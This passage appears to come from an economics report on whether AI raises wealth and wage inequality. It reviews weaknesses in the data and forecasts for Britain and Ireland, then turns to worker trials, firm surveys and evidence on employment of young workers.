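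The early AI figures are a weak point. National accounts for 1995 recorded software but did not list AI separately, and few companies reported what they spent on it. Skare and colleagues combined corporate reports, industry databases and earlier research. Estimates for the 1990s from such sources depend heavily on which software counts as AI and how the researcher fills the gaps. Assuming growth of 20 per cent a year, for example, would produce a smooth upward curve regardless of what firms bought.

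Falling computer prices complicate measures of both computer capital and AI capital. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, handle this with a quality-adjusted price index. They find that AI still has a small weight in American production, and it must have been even smaller before 2020.

There is also little independent evidence. Three economies over 26 years give at most 78 yearly observations if the EU counts as one economy. Counting the 27 member states separately raises the total to about 750, but many of these countries share a currency, a central bank and the same market booms. Reliable figures on AI in Latvia or Portugal in 1995 would be even harder to find than figures for the EU as a whole.

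### When both series rise

AI capital grew in all three economies over these 26 years, but so did many other things, such as the average age of the population and the number of mobile phones. Any two series that rise steadily will be strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other. These invented figures for one country show how misleading such a correlation can be.

| Year | AI capital | Change | Wealth share of the richest tenth | Change, points |
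|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 60% | – |
| 2 | 14 | +4 | 61% | +1 |
| 3 | 16 | +2 | 63% | +2 |
| 4 | 20 | +4 | 64% | +1 |
| 5 | 22 | +2 | 66% | +2 |
| 6 | 26 | +4 | 67% | +1 |

The correlation between AI capital and the wealth share is 0.98, and in a regression each additional unit of AI capital is associated with a wealth share 0.46 points higher. But the wealth share grew slowest in the years when AI capital grew fastest. A regression on the yearly changes gives −0.5 points per unit, so the positive result comes entirely from the upward trend in both series.

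Skare and colleagues used panel-corrected standard errors, which address a different problem. Ordinary standard errors assume that the regression's errors are equally large in every economy and unrelated between economies. The correction allows for errors that are larger in the United States than in Japan, and that move together in a year such as 2008. It changes the estimated margin of error around b but not b itself. Even if it tripled the ordinary standard error of 0.04 in the invented example, the misleading estimate of 0.46 would still be statistically significant.

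If falling interest rates raised share and house prices while firms were buying more computers, the regression's estimate of AI's effect would include the effect of interest rates, even if the standard errors were small. Causation could also run from wealth to AI, because rich investors supply much of the money for new technology companies.

Year effects would remove any trend that all the economies share. But if the EU counts as one economy, the estimate would then depend on comparing only three economies, which also differ in taxes, ageing and share ownership.

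Using yearly changes, or differencing, would also remove a steady trend specific to one country, but it would miss slow effects. If AI takes five years to raise profits, this year's investment will have no relation to this year's change in wealth. Five-year changes are a reasonable compromise, but the period from 1995 to 2020 contains only five non-overlapping ones per economy, or 15 in total if the EU counts as one economy.

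The study therefore shows that AI capital and wealth inequality were positively correlated, but it is weak evidence that one caused the other. That evidence would be weak with any choice of standard errors because the study covers so few economies.

### Four ways to measure a fortune

A test of AI's effect also needs good data on wealth, which governments record much less completely than income. Researchers use four main sources.

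In household surveys, people report what they own and owe. These surveys cover ordinary families well, but a random sample of 5,000 households contains only about five from the richest 0.1 per cent, and some of those will refuse to answer.

Tax records cover the rich better, but in most countries they show income from assets and not the assets themselves. Researchers therefore divide the income by an assumed rate of return:

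wealth = income from an asset / assumed rate of return

Economists can estimate the value of a family's shares from its dividends, a method called capitalisation. A family with $40,000 of dividends owns $1 million of shares if shares pay 4 per cent, but $2 million if they pay 2 per cent. The method is badly suited to an AI boom because many young technology companies pay no dividends. In its simplest form, it divides the value of all shares among households in proportion to their dividends, so it assigns part of a founder's fortune to people who own shares in banks or oil companies.

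Estate records show the wealth of people who die. If one in 50 people of a given age and sex dies in a year, each estate represents 50 living people. But the rich live longer, and if only one in 80 of them dies, counting each estate as 50 people misses more than a third of the living rich.

Rich lists, such as the *Forbes* list, estimate individual fortunes mostly from known holdings in companies. They cover very few people, and the World Inequality Lab stresses that millionaires with less than a billion dollars together own much more than billionaires do.

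In *Global wealth inequality on WID.world*, Bajard, Bauluz and colleagues (2025) compare the World Inequality Database (WID) with the *Forbes* list for 2024, then use the list to correct the database.

| Region | Billionaires, WID | Billionaires, *Forbes* | Their wealth, WID | Their wealth, *Forbes* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1,830 | 932 | $6.4 trillion | $6.2 trillion |
| Europe | 246 | 562 | $1.0 trillion | $3.0 trillion |
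| East Asia | 808 | 601 | $2.8 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| World | 3,514 | 2,781 | $13.3 trillion | $14.2 trillion |

The *Forbes* and WID totals are close for the world but differ by a factor of three for Europe. Bajard and colleagues think the world totals agree because errors in opposite directions offset each other. *Forbes* often counts a whole family as one billionaire, which raises its figures, but it tends to overlook fortunes spread over many investments. For some countries, including China and India, WID already relied on rich lists, so the two sources are not fully independent.

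Where *Forbes* reports more billionaire wealth than WID, WID raises its estimate of wealth at the top and lowers its estimates for everyone else in proportion. This correction can greatly change the share of the top 0.001 per cent, but it affects the share of the top 1 per cent less. It also strengthens the upward trend at the very top. Because *Forbes* values fortunes largely at current share prices, a stock market boom can now raise a country's top wealth share in WID even if nobody there has collected new data on household wealth.

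### How many countries have real data

WID covers almost every country, but only 34 have wealth distributions of their own. These countries hold about three-quarters of the world's household wealth. Many of the series are out of date. Bajard and colleagues give dates for nine countries, and only the American and Indian series reach 2022. The others, including those for China, South Korea and the Netherlands, end between 2013 and 2017. For years after a series ends, and for countries without one, WID estimates the wealth distribution from the income distribution.

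To do this, WID ranks every country and year by the income share of the richest tenth, from 0 for the most equal to 1 for the least. It then averages the wealth distributions it has observed, with more weight on those of similar rank:

weight = exp(−½ × (difference in rank / 0.27)²)

A country whose rank differs by a quarter of the ranking still gets 65 per cent of the weight given to a country with the same rank. Because the averaging is so broad, an imputed wealth share responds only weakly to changes in income inequality. The only other thing that affects it is the *Forbes* correction.

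Japan is one of the countries whose wealth distribution WID imputes, so WID provides almost no separate evidence on whether AI raised wealth inequality there. The same applies to China after 2015, which covers all the years of generative AI.

The Swiss bank UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* is an alternative source that covers 56 markets. It takes much of its data on total wealth from the OECD but derives the distribution from a model based on macroeconomic variables. UBS and OECD figures can therefore be similar for a country's total wealth but differ on its inequality. A regression of UBS's Gini coefficients on investment or growth might partly recover the model's assumptions. UBS also changed some of its methods for this edition and warns against comparing it with earlier ones, so a panel built from successive reports would include changes that result only from the new methods.

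Estimates of the level of wealth inequality also differ between sources. UBS puts the wealth Gini at 0.74 in Sweden, 0.67 in Germany and 0.54 in Italy, while Pfeffer and Waitkus found 0.868, 0.776 and 0.596 in household data. The countries rank in the same order, but the gaps between the two sources are larger than most ten-year changes within a country. The estimates differ partly because Pfeffer and Waitkus studied working-age households in earlier years, while UBS estimates the wealth of all adults. The OECD's work on household wealth is better for comparing levels because it aligns the data with national accounts, but it covers only 22 countries.

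### Pensions and housing

UBS counts private pension funds as wealth but leaves out state pensions unless the state has set aside money to pay for them. This makes countries that rely on unfunded state pensions look more unequal, even if their pensioners receive the same amount. In the report's first example, five households had wealth of 0, 0, 20, 80 and 400, and the Gini was 0.70. If each household also has a pension worth 50 in a private fund, its measured wealth rises by 50 and the Gini drops to 0.47. If the state promises the same pension out of future taxes, the Gini stays at 0.70.

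A reform that moves workers from state to private pensions would therefore lower measured wealth inequality even if nobody's retirement income changed. It would also give ordinary workers a stake in share prices, including those of AI companies.

Homes are the main asset of most families outside the wealthiest group. According to UBS, financial assets make up 79 per cent of gross household wealth in the United States, 69 per cent in Japan, 44 per cent in Germany and 26 per cent in India. House prices therefore affect household wealth more in India and Germany, while share prices affect it more in the United States. But a country's mix of assets is a poor guide to its wealth inequality. UBS puts the wealth Gini at 0.53 in Japan and 0.74 in India, although Japanese households hold far more of their wealth in financial assets. These assets include bank deposits and pensions, and inequality depends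 more on who owns them than on their total value.

### What else predicts wealth inequality

Wealth inequality also changed a great deal before AI existed. In a chapter for the OECD, Alfani and Schifano trace it back to 1820 in France, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States, and find a slow rise in the 19th century followed by declines. Studies of recent decades cite housing equity as a reason wealth inequality differs between rich countries, and less progressive taxes as a reason it increased in the United States.

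A simpler predictor is the ratio of wealth to pay. If a country's households own wealth worth 600 and its workers earn 100 a year, the ratio is 6. When the ratio is high, it takes longer to build typical wealth from wages, which favours people who already own assets. *The wealth-to-salary ratio* (2026) compares this ratio with wealth and income Ginis in a range of countries. Its model predicts that a higher ratio accompanies higher inequality, and the pattern is clearest in advanced, long-established economies. Even there, the paper reports statistical significance only for income inequality, and it treats the relation as an association.

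The ratio of wealth to pay is relevant to AI because it can rise in two ways. If wealth stays at 600 while machines take over workers' tasks and total pay falls from 100 to 90, the ratio rises from 6 to 6.7. It rises by the same amount if pay stays at 100 and higher share prices increase wealth to 670, so we can't tell from the ratio alone which has happened. The model also assumes a closed economy, which is a poor fit for countries where households own many foreign shares.

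### Who gains when AI shares rise

AI's effect on wealth has been easiest to see in share prices. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, reports that AI firms grew from 24 to 40 per cent of the American stock market's value between 2022 and 2025. This means that the total value of AI firms, relative to that of all other firms, was about 2.1 times as high in 2025 as in 2022. The figure depends on which companies count as AI firms, and Aldasoro and colleagues' *Online annex* uses a list of 298. AI firms' share of the market also rose in other economies that produce chips and other AI equipment, but by less. Stock markets with few such firms generally did worse.

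The effect of rising share prices on wealth inequality depends on who owns the shares. Suppose the richest tenth own 60 per cent of a country's wealth and hold 40 per cent of it in shares, while everyone else holds 10 per cent of their wealth in shares. If share prices rise by 25 per cent, the richest tenth's wealth grows from 60 to 66 and everyone else's from 40 to 41, so the richest tenth then own 61.7 per cent of the total. If everyone else also held 40 per cent in shares, perhaps through pension funds, the richest tenth would still own 60 per cent.

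The United States is much closer to the first case. The poorer half of American households hold 1.1 per cent of shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026) shows that the wealth of the top 0.1 per cent grew by $2.6 trillion, to $25.1 trillion, between early 2025 and early 2026. Their shares and mutual funds grew by $2.0 trillion, nearly four-fifths of the increase. Some of this growth may come from new purchases, but most of it probably comes from higher prices.

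Pensions are much more evenly spread. According to Federal Reserve figures for early 2026, the top 1 per cent hold about 12 per cent of the money in defined-contribution plans, in which the worker's pension depends on the investments. They hold about 7 per cent of defined-benefit pensions, in which the employer promises a fixed amount. Higher share prices directly raise defined-contribution pensions. In defined-benefit plans, the gain goes mainly to the employer, who needs to contribute less.

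The top 1 per cent's share of American wealth rose from 30.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.7 per cent a year later, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026). The increase was modest given the strong stock market, because other households own homes, pensions and some shares. In the first quarter of 2026 the top 1 per cent's wealth fell by about 0.6 per cent.

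The choice of measure matters more over a longer period. Fortune (2026) reports that over about fifteen years to late 2025, the wealth of the top 0.1 per cent grew from $6.5 trillion to $24.9 trillion, and that of the poorer half from $0.33 trillion to $4.25 trillion. The gap in dollars more than tripled. But the poorer half's wealth rose from 5 per cent to 17 per cent of that of the top 0.1 per cent, because the period starts after the housing crash had wiped out most of the poorer half's wealth.

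These accounts are among the timeliest official wealth data anywhere, but they combine quarterly totals for the whole economy with a household survey held only every three years. Between surveys, they show the rising value of the shares each group probably owns, so they could miss many small investors entering the market. They also don't separate AI shares from others.

Elsewhere, pension systems and tax rules give more people a stake in the stock market. Noema magazine reported in 2024 that about 15 million Australians belong to pension funds that held $2.3 trillion in 2023, more than the country's yearly output. Japan expanded its tax-free investment accounts in 2024. A rise in American AI shares could therefore increase the wealth of an ordinary Australian worker more than that of a poorer American household.

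UBS estimates that average wealth per adult in South Korea grew by more than 55 per cent after inflation between 2020 and 2025, while median wealth grew by about 12 per cent. The number of billionaires rose from 31 to 52 in the latest year, and their total wealth rose by 139 per cent. The country's chip exports make AI a plausible cause of part of this, but UBS does not separate AI from other causes, and it estimates the distribution of wealth with a model.

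### Why a price gain is not evidence of automation

CBS News quotes the economist Mark Zandi, who attributes the growing American wealth gap partly to surging share prices, and it credits much of the market's rise to investment in AI. Both claims are plausible, but neither implies that machines have taken over people's work. A simple formula for the price of a share shows why:

price = next year's payment to shareholders / (required return − expected growth)

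The required return is the yearly return that investors demand for holding the share. Three changes each raise the share's price by the same amount.

| | Payment | Required return | Expected growth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $5.00 | 8% | 3% | $100 |
| Higher profits now | $6.25 | 8% | 3% | $125 |
| Faster growth expected | $5.00 | 8% | 4% | $125 |
| Lower required return | $5.00 | 7% | 3% | $125 |

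Only the first change involves profits a company has already made. The second may reflect automation that investors expect in ten years, or expectations that turn out to be wrong. The third could come from lower interest rates unrelated to AI.

Even when profits have already risen, the increase may not come from automating work. A chipmaker earns money when a cloud company buys its chips, whether or not anyone uses them to replace a worker. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that the world invests about $500 billion a year in AI, and note that chip exporters have gained from higher prices as well as higher sales. In South Korea, five firms accounted for 43 per cent of export earnings in early 2026, up from 27 per cent two years before. The gains to these firms' owners are evidence of a boom in building AI, and perhaps of market power.

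If automation had produced most of the gains, firms that use AI should by now be saving a great deal on labour. Aldasoro and colleagues found only limited job displacement up to mid-2026, with early signs in call centres and some other occupations. E-Commerce Times' *Experts Warn AI Could Deepen Income Inequality* cites a February 2026 study in which 90 per cent of firms reported no measurable productivity gain from AI, although share prices had already risen. Much of the increase in wealth therefore came before the automation that might justify it, though investors may have correctly anticipated later savings.

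Price gains are also a poor test of the theory that automation concentrates wealth by raising the return on capital, because asset prices do not change in either Moll and colleagues' model or Bayraktar's.

Expected automation can also reduce shareholders' wealth. In February 2026, shares in subscription software companies fell because investors feared that AI would disrupt those businesses. Much the same expectations about AI enriched the owners of AI companies. If investors have been too optimistic about AI companies, which Aldasoro and colleagues consider a key risk, a fall in their share prices would reduce measured wealth inequality even if firms kept automating.

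## Generative AI within countries: forecasts and first results since 2023

Automation of routine tasks mostly held down low and middle wages, but generative AI can also do many of the tasks in well-paid jobs. If it holds down high wages instead, wage inequality could fall.

These forecasts come from models that show what would happen if AI took over an amount of work chosen by the economist. They don't predict how much automation will occur. Observed results cover only a few years and concern output, hiring and employment much more than household income or wealth.

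### A forecast for wages and wealth in Britain

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) used a survey of 28,588 British employees from 2016 to 2020 to examine who is exposed to AI and who owns assets. It ranked occupations by exposure and classed the highest-ranked, which made up 30 per cent of hours worked, as exposed. About 60 per cent of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in these occupations, compared with only 15 per cent at the 10th percentile. Exposure to routine automation fell with income, from nearly 50 per cent among the lowest incomes to less than 20 per cent among the highest. High earners also owned most of the wealth and held more of it in shares and other assets whose returns might rise with AI.

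Rockall and colleagues put these patterns into the model of Moll and colleagues, in which automation raises the return on wealth. It treats each percentile of the income distribution as a separate kind of work, with this wage:

wage = (1 − machines' share of the tasks) × weight of the work in output × total output / number of workers

In these forecasts, pay in an occupation falls as machines take over more of its tasks, while higher total output raises pay in every occupation. Nobody becomes unemployed or changes occupation. Suppose AI raises output by 10.6 per cent, as in the main forecast. If machines' share of a cleaner's tasks stays at 30 per cent, the cleaner's pay rises from £20,000 to £22,120. If their share of an accountant's tasks rises from 30 to 42 per cent, the accountant's pay falls from £60,000 to about £54,980. The accountant then earns about 2.5 times as much as the cleaner,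 down from 3 times.

The table compares routine automation between 1980 and 2014 with three forecasts for AI between 2014 and 2048. Gini coefficients are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Change in the model | Routine automation | AI, main forecast | AI complements some workers | Firms choose how much AI to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini, points | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini, points | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
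| Capital's share of income, points | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

In the main forecast, wage inequality falls because AI displaces tasks in high-wage jobs. Wealth inequality rises because the return on capital goes up and high earners own most of the capital. For the very highest earners, the extra capital income exceeds the lost wages, so their total income still grows.

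The result for wealth depends heavily on how much income AI is assumed to move from labour to capital. Rockall and colleagues could not know this amount, so they used the same 5.5 points as for routine automation. In every column of the table, the wealth Gini rises by about 1.3 points for each point added to capital's share, regardless of whose tasks the machines take over. The figure of 7.18 would therefore change roughly in proportion if AI moved more or less income to capital than routine automation did.

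The dates are also nominal, since the American version of the model would take generations to reach its new steady state.

### Complementarity and the choice to adopt

AI complements workers when it makes them more productive instead of replacing them. Rockall and colleagues measured this with an index based on job descriptions. A job scores higher if it involves responsibility for other people's health, face-to-face contact or long training, because employers are then more likely to give workers AI than to replace them with it. In Britain, the score rises with income up to about the 80th percentile and then levels off, so many of the workers most exposed to AI are also among the most likely to benefit from it.

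In the model, complementarity raises the weight of one kind of work in output and lowers the weights of other kinds, because the weights must add up to one. Suppose accountants' and cleaners' work start with equal weights, and AI raises the first by 6 per cent and lowers the second by 6 per cent. The accountant then earns about £58,280 and the cleaner about £20,790, a ratio of 2.8. With Rockall and colleagues' weights, the wage Gini falls by only 0.22 points, so slightly stronger complementarity would probably turn the fall into a rise. They also tried a version in which complementarity makes the whole economy more productive. Output grows by 12.2 per cent and all workers gain, but the two Ginis change by the same amounts.

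The last column shows the forecast without the assumption that firms use machines for every task machines can do. Instead, a firm adopts a machine only if the savings on wages exceed the cost. If an AI system costs £15,000 a year and can do half of a job, a firm would gain £15,000 by using it for a £60,000 job but lose £5,000 by using it for a £20,000 job. Firms therefore automate much more high-wage work. Capital's share of income and the wealth Gini both rise by nearly twice as much as in the main forecast.

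The size of this effect is uncertain, because Rockall and colleagues assumed that the cost of adopting AI falls by 80 per cent, as the price of industrial robots did between 1980 and 2014. This version of the model is also very sensitive to the cost of capital. A 15 per cent tax on capital lowers the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but cuts output by 26.9 per cent, more than the whole gain from AI. The direction of the effect is more credible, since the incentive to automate expensive work does not depend on the exact cost of adopting AI.

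### Robots and AI in 52 countries

Ribeiro and Prettner (2025), in *The Skill Premium Across Countries in the Era of Industrial Robots*, simulated how robots and AI affect the skill premium, which is the wage of high-skilled workers divided by the wage of everyone else. If all 52 countries had as many robots per worker as South Korea, the premium would rise by 187 per cent on average. If they all invested as much in AI per worker as the United States, it would fall by 28 per cent. When Ribeiro and Prettner instead multiplied each country's own robots or AI investment by up to ten, both the rise and the fall were largest in high-income countries.

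The opposite signs follow from which workers each technology replaces. In the model, robots replace low-skilled workers and AI replaces high-skilled ones. But more AI also makes skilled work cheaper, so firms want more of it, which can raise the demand for skilled people. The balance between the two effects depends on two parameters:

skill premium = terms that AI does not affect × S^(γ/φ − 1)

Here S measures the skilled work done by people and AI together, so it grows with AI. The parameter φ measures how easily AI replaces skilled workers, and γ measures how easily firms replace skilled work with unskilled work. Ribeiro and Prettner set γ at one third. The table shows the effect on the premium if AI raises S by 20 per cent.

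| φ | Exponent of S | Change in the skill premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.33 | −5.9% |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | +0.33 | +6.3% |

AI narrows the wage gap only if φ is larger than γ. Ribeiro and Prettner based the corresponding parameter for robots on published estimates, but they set φ at 0.50 without an estimate. When they tried 0.1 instead, a tenfold increase in AI raised the premium by 4.4 per cent in high-income countries. The simulation therefore can't test whether AI narrows the gap, because the chosen value of φ determines the result.

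Their choice is plausible. They argued in April 2025 that AI substitutes less well for skilled workers than robots do for unskilled ones, because people still had to correct its code and interpret its diagnoses. But AI models have since become much better at programming on their own, which would justify a higher φ and a larger fall in the premium.

The differences between countries are less convincing. The data are from 2019, before generative AI, and the premiums are model estimates, not wage records. They range from 4.37 in Japan to 0.67 in Iceland, and Iceland's figure would mean that skilled workers there earn a third less than everyone else. The effect may also be stronger in rich countries partly because a tenfold increase adds far more AI where there is already a lot. When Ribeiro and Prettner gave every country South Korea's number of robots per worker instead, the premium tended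 to rise most in countries far from the technological frontier.

Treating high-skilled workers as a single group may also be too broad. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) presents a theory in which wages depend on a worker's role in relation to AI. Wages rise faster than national output for people who are essential for building AI, such as machine learning engineers, and fall for people whom AI can replace, such as routine coders and translators. Wages grow in line with output for teachers, doctors and others whom AI helps but cannot replace. AI could therefore narrow the average wage gap between graduates and other workers while widening the wage gaps among graduates.

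The two models also imply different effects of education on wage gaps. Ribeiro and Prettner calculate that the skill premium would fall by 37 per cent on average if every country had Sweden's share of high-skilled workers. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the ratio between the wages of AI builders and replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI is. Replaceable workers have to compete with the price of AI, and employers outside the AI industry have to match the industry's pay for engineers. Training more engineers would not narrow the gap while AI is spreading through the economy.

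### Job losses in Ireland

Displaced workers in these models earn less but stay in work. In a microsimulation for Ireland, ESRI instead assumed that they lose their jobs. In its central scenario, AI eliminates 7 per cent of jobs, raises the remaining workers' wages by an average of 2.6 per cent, and adds 0.4 percentage points to the return on financial assets.

ESRI divided the job losses among occupations according to their exposure to AI, assigning fewer losses where AI complements workers. General and keyboard clerks lose 18 per cent of their jobs and computing professionals 14 per cent, while health professionals lose none. About 5 per cent of people in each of the two richest tenths of households become unemployed, compared with less than 1 per cent in each of the two poorest. Before taxes and benefits, the income loss equals about 1 per cent of disposable income in the poorest tenth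 and 6 per cent in the second-richest. Taxes and benefits offset almost all of the loss in the poorest fifth and about half at the top.

Richer households lose more on average, but inequality still rises. In all of ESRI's scenarios, which had job losses of up to 10 per cent and wage gains of up to 5 per cent, the Gini coefficient of disposable income rose by between 0.3 and 1.2 points. An example with six households can show why. Two have €20,000 a year and four have €60,000. If someone in one of the richer households loses their job and its income falls to €20,000, the four richer households together lose 17 per cent of their income and the two poorer ones lose nothing. But half the households now have €20,000, up from a third, and the Gini rises from 19 to 25 points.

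In both the British and Irish forecasts, AI affects well-paid workers most. Their results for inequality differ because displaced workers lose part of their pay in the British forecast and their jobs in the Irish one. They also measure inequality differently. The British forecast uses a wage Gini, which leaves out people without a wage and so could fall in the Irish scenario too.

Some of ESRI's assumptions exaggerate the effect. It assumes that everyone who loses a job is still out of work after nine months, when the insurance-based unemployment benefit has run out, and that nobody moves to another occupation. The capital income effect may also be too large. ESRI assumed that financial assets earned about 1 per cent a year, the interest rate on long-term bank deposits, so an extra 0.4 points raises income from them by 40 per cent. If households earned 4 per cent, the increase would be only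 10 per cent. This affects the smallest rise in the Gini, 0.3 points, which comes entirely from capital income. However, the survey covers the richest 1 per cent badly, so it may miss much of the capital income at the top.

The number of lost jobs is the least certain assumption. The 7 per cent figure comes from a 2023 estimate for the United States by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, who assumed that AI would replace any job in which it could do at least half of the tasks. ESRI suggests that its scenario could be an upper bound, partly because Daron Acemoglu estimated a loss of only about 1 per cent. Neither estimate reflects what the models of 2026 can do, so losses could exceed 7 per cent. The effect on public finances also varies widely. Across ESRI's scenarios, the change in income tax and social insurance revenue, net of welfare spending, ranges from a gain of 14 per cent to a loss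 of nearly a quarter.

### Trials with individual workers

The forecasts rely on assumptions about which workers AI helps or replaces. Trials measure how much AI helps people in a particular job by comparing the output of workers given access to it with that of workers without it. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten such studies, two of which used a natural experiment instead of random assignment. AI helped weaker workers more in seven of the ten, which covered advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. It helped stronger workers more in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating.

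*When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) reports that AI raised the rate at which novice customer-support agents solved problems by 35 per cent and left that of the best agents unchanged. In professional writing, AI reduced the spread in quality by roughly 40 per cent. A likely reason is that AI gives novices and experts much the same draft, and a good draft improves a novice's work more. Some consultants and entrepreneurs, however, did worse with AI than without it, probably because they trusted it on tasks that it did badly.

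These results may not hold for the next generation of AI, even for the same workers. Benzell and Myers show why with a model of a job that has two tasks. Each worker hands a task to AI only if AI does it better. Suppose the tasks are drafting and judgement, and output is the square root of the product of drafting skill and judgement skill. A strong worker has a skill of 16 in both tasks, a weak worker has 4 in both, and AI can only draft.

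| AI's drafting skill | Strong worker's output | Weak worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 16 | 4 | 12 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 2.0 |

At first only the weak worker uses AI, and the difference between the two workers shrinks. Once AI drafts better than the strong worker, both use it, and the strong worker's better judgement widens the difference again. Benzell and Myers measure inequality by this difference. The ratio between the two workers, which is closer to what a Gini coefficient measures, stays at 2 in the example, so the later widening is less serious than it looks.

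The result also depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks. Suppose the more productive worker has skills of 4 in drafting and 25 in judgement, and the other has 9 and 4. Their outputs are 10 and 6. An AI with a drafting skill of 9 raises the first worker's output to 15 and leaves the second's at 6, so both the difference and the ratio between their outputs increase from the start.

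Even a stable result would not show how AI affects inequality across the economy. The trials measure output, not pay, and they keep the staff and the job fixed. If AI lets ten support agents do the work of fifteen, a trial can show that the ten became more equal in output, but not that the company no longer needs the other five. Trials within one occupation also do not measure changes in the gap between occupations.

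The gains from AI may not go to workers at all. Chen and Meng argue that when AI makes workers' output more alike, value shifts to things AI cannot copy, such as private data, computing power and distribution networks, which have few owners. In their model, total inequality can rise or fall. It is more likely to rise if a few firms control the best AI than if everyone can buy it cheaply, and it also depends on how much firms share their profits with their staff. They present this as a mechanism still to be tested.

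### What firms report

Firm surveys cover a whole economy, but they rely on managers' judgement. The Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 French firms between February and April 2026 (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Of the firms using it, 31 per cent said it had already made them more productive. Firms most often named a lack of suitable uses as the main obstacle to using it more (38 per cent).

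According to Genre and Parpais, the same firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, but do not expect to cut their prices much. If they are right, customers will gain little, and most of the savings will go to profits or to the wages of the remaining staff. Past experience with the labour share suggests that owners could get a good part of these savings. However, managers' expectations about AI may be as wrong as those of investors.

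Using a survey of euro-area firms, the Banque de France (2026) found that in manufacturing and services, firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth, while construction and trade show no clear pattern. This does not contradict the French survey, in which managers estimated what AI would do to their own staffing, because the euro-area survey compares firms with each other. A growing firm has more money for AI and more reason to hire, so it can expect to add staff even if AI reduces the number of workers it needs.

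Total employment has not fallen noticeably so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on total employment. These findings are evidence against large job losses up to about 2025, but they do not rule out losses for particular groups.

### Young workers

Young people in exposed occupations show the clearest signs of a loss. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Relative to the other three, employment in the most exposed fifths therefore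 fell by about 19 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2 per cent, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses, so the 19 per cent does not mean that AI put a fifth of these young people out of work. If a graduate takes a job in a shop instead of an insurance office, the exposed group loses a job and the comparison group gains one. Both changes widen the gap, even though the graduate is employed and may only be earning less.

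Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and that base pay hardly changed. A study of wages would therefore miss most of what happened. The Irish simulation also misses this pattern, because it selects who loses a job at random within each occupation, regardless of age.

Whether AI caused the gap is still in dispute. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 17.9 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9.1 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8.0 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Controlling for education is difficult because a generally poor job market for graduates could explain the gap without AI, but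 AI may also be the reason that market is poor. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data, and exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that AI is not the most plausible explanation for the relative decline. They were responding to an earlier version of the research, which put the decline at 16 per cent. The later data weaken one rival explanation, interest rates, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

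The best evidence for AI's role comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. Where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, young workers' employment grew about 10 per cent less. Where working with Claude was more common, employment among workers over 40 was slightly higher. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. The researchers still call their findings descriptive, not causal. That caution is fair, but AI now seems a likely contributor.

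Studies from other countries suggest a similar pattern, but their evidence is weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites British research that found hiring slowed at highly exposed firms after the release of ChatGPT, particularly for junior posts. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, dates the start of such declines in the United States and Britain to 2022. ChatGPT was released on 30 November that year, so any decline that began earlier must have had another cause.

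The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs. Employment of young workers appears to be slowing, and the first redundancies that firms attribute to AI are mainly in finance and computing. But the Treasury warns that some firms use AI as an excuse for redundancies with other causes.

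The Canadian findings are the most tentative. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* reports little sign of a large effect, though some people seem to find it harder to get a job in the most exposed occupations. Total employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. It grew more slowly among younger employees, as in the United States, but also among the less educated, who tend to work in less exposed jobs. AI is therefore unlikely to explain the slower growth among the less educated, and whatever does explain it may also have affected young Canadians.

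## Generative AI and the gap between rich and poor countries

Generative AI can change the income gap between countries, whatever its effect on inequality within them. The relative gap widens when average income grows by a larger percentage in rich countries than in poor ones, even if both gain. If income per person rises by 5 per cent in a country where it was $60,000 and by 2 per cent in one where it was $2,000, the ratio between them rises from 30 to 30.9.

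Most of the evidence on generative AI points towards a wider gap between rich and poor countries. This evidence consists of AI usage records, one year of growth figures and several models. The size of the gap depends heavily on how quickly poorer countries adopt AI, which is what economists know least about.

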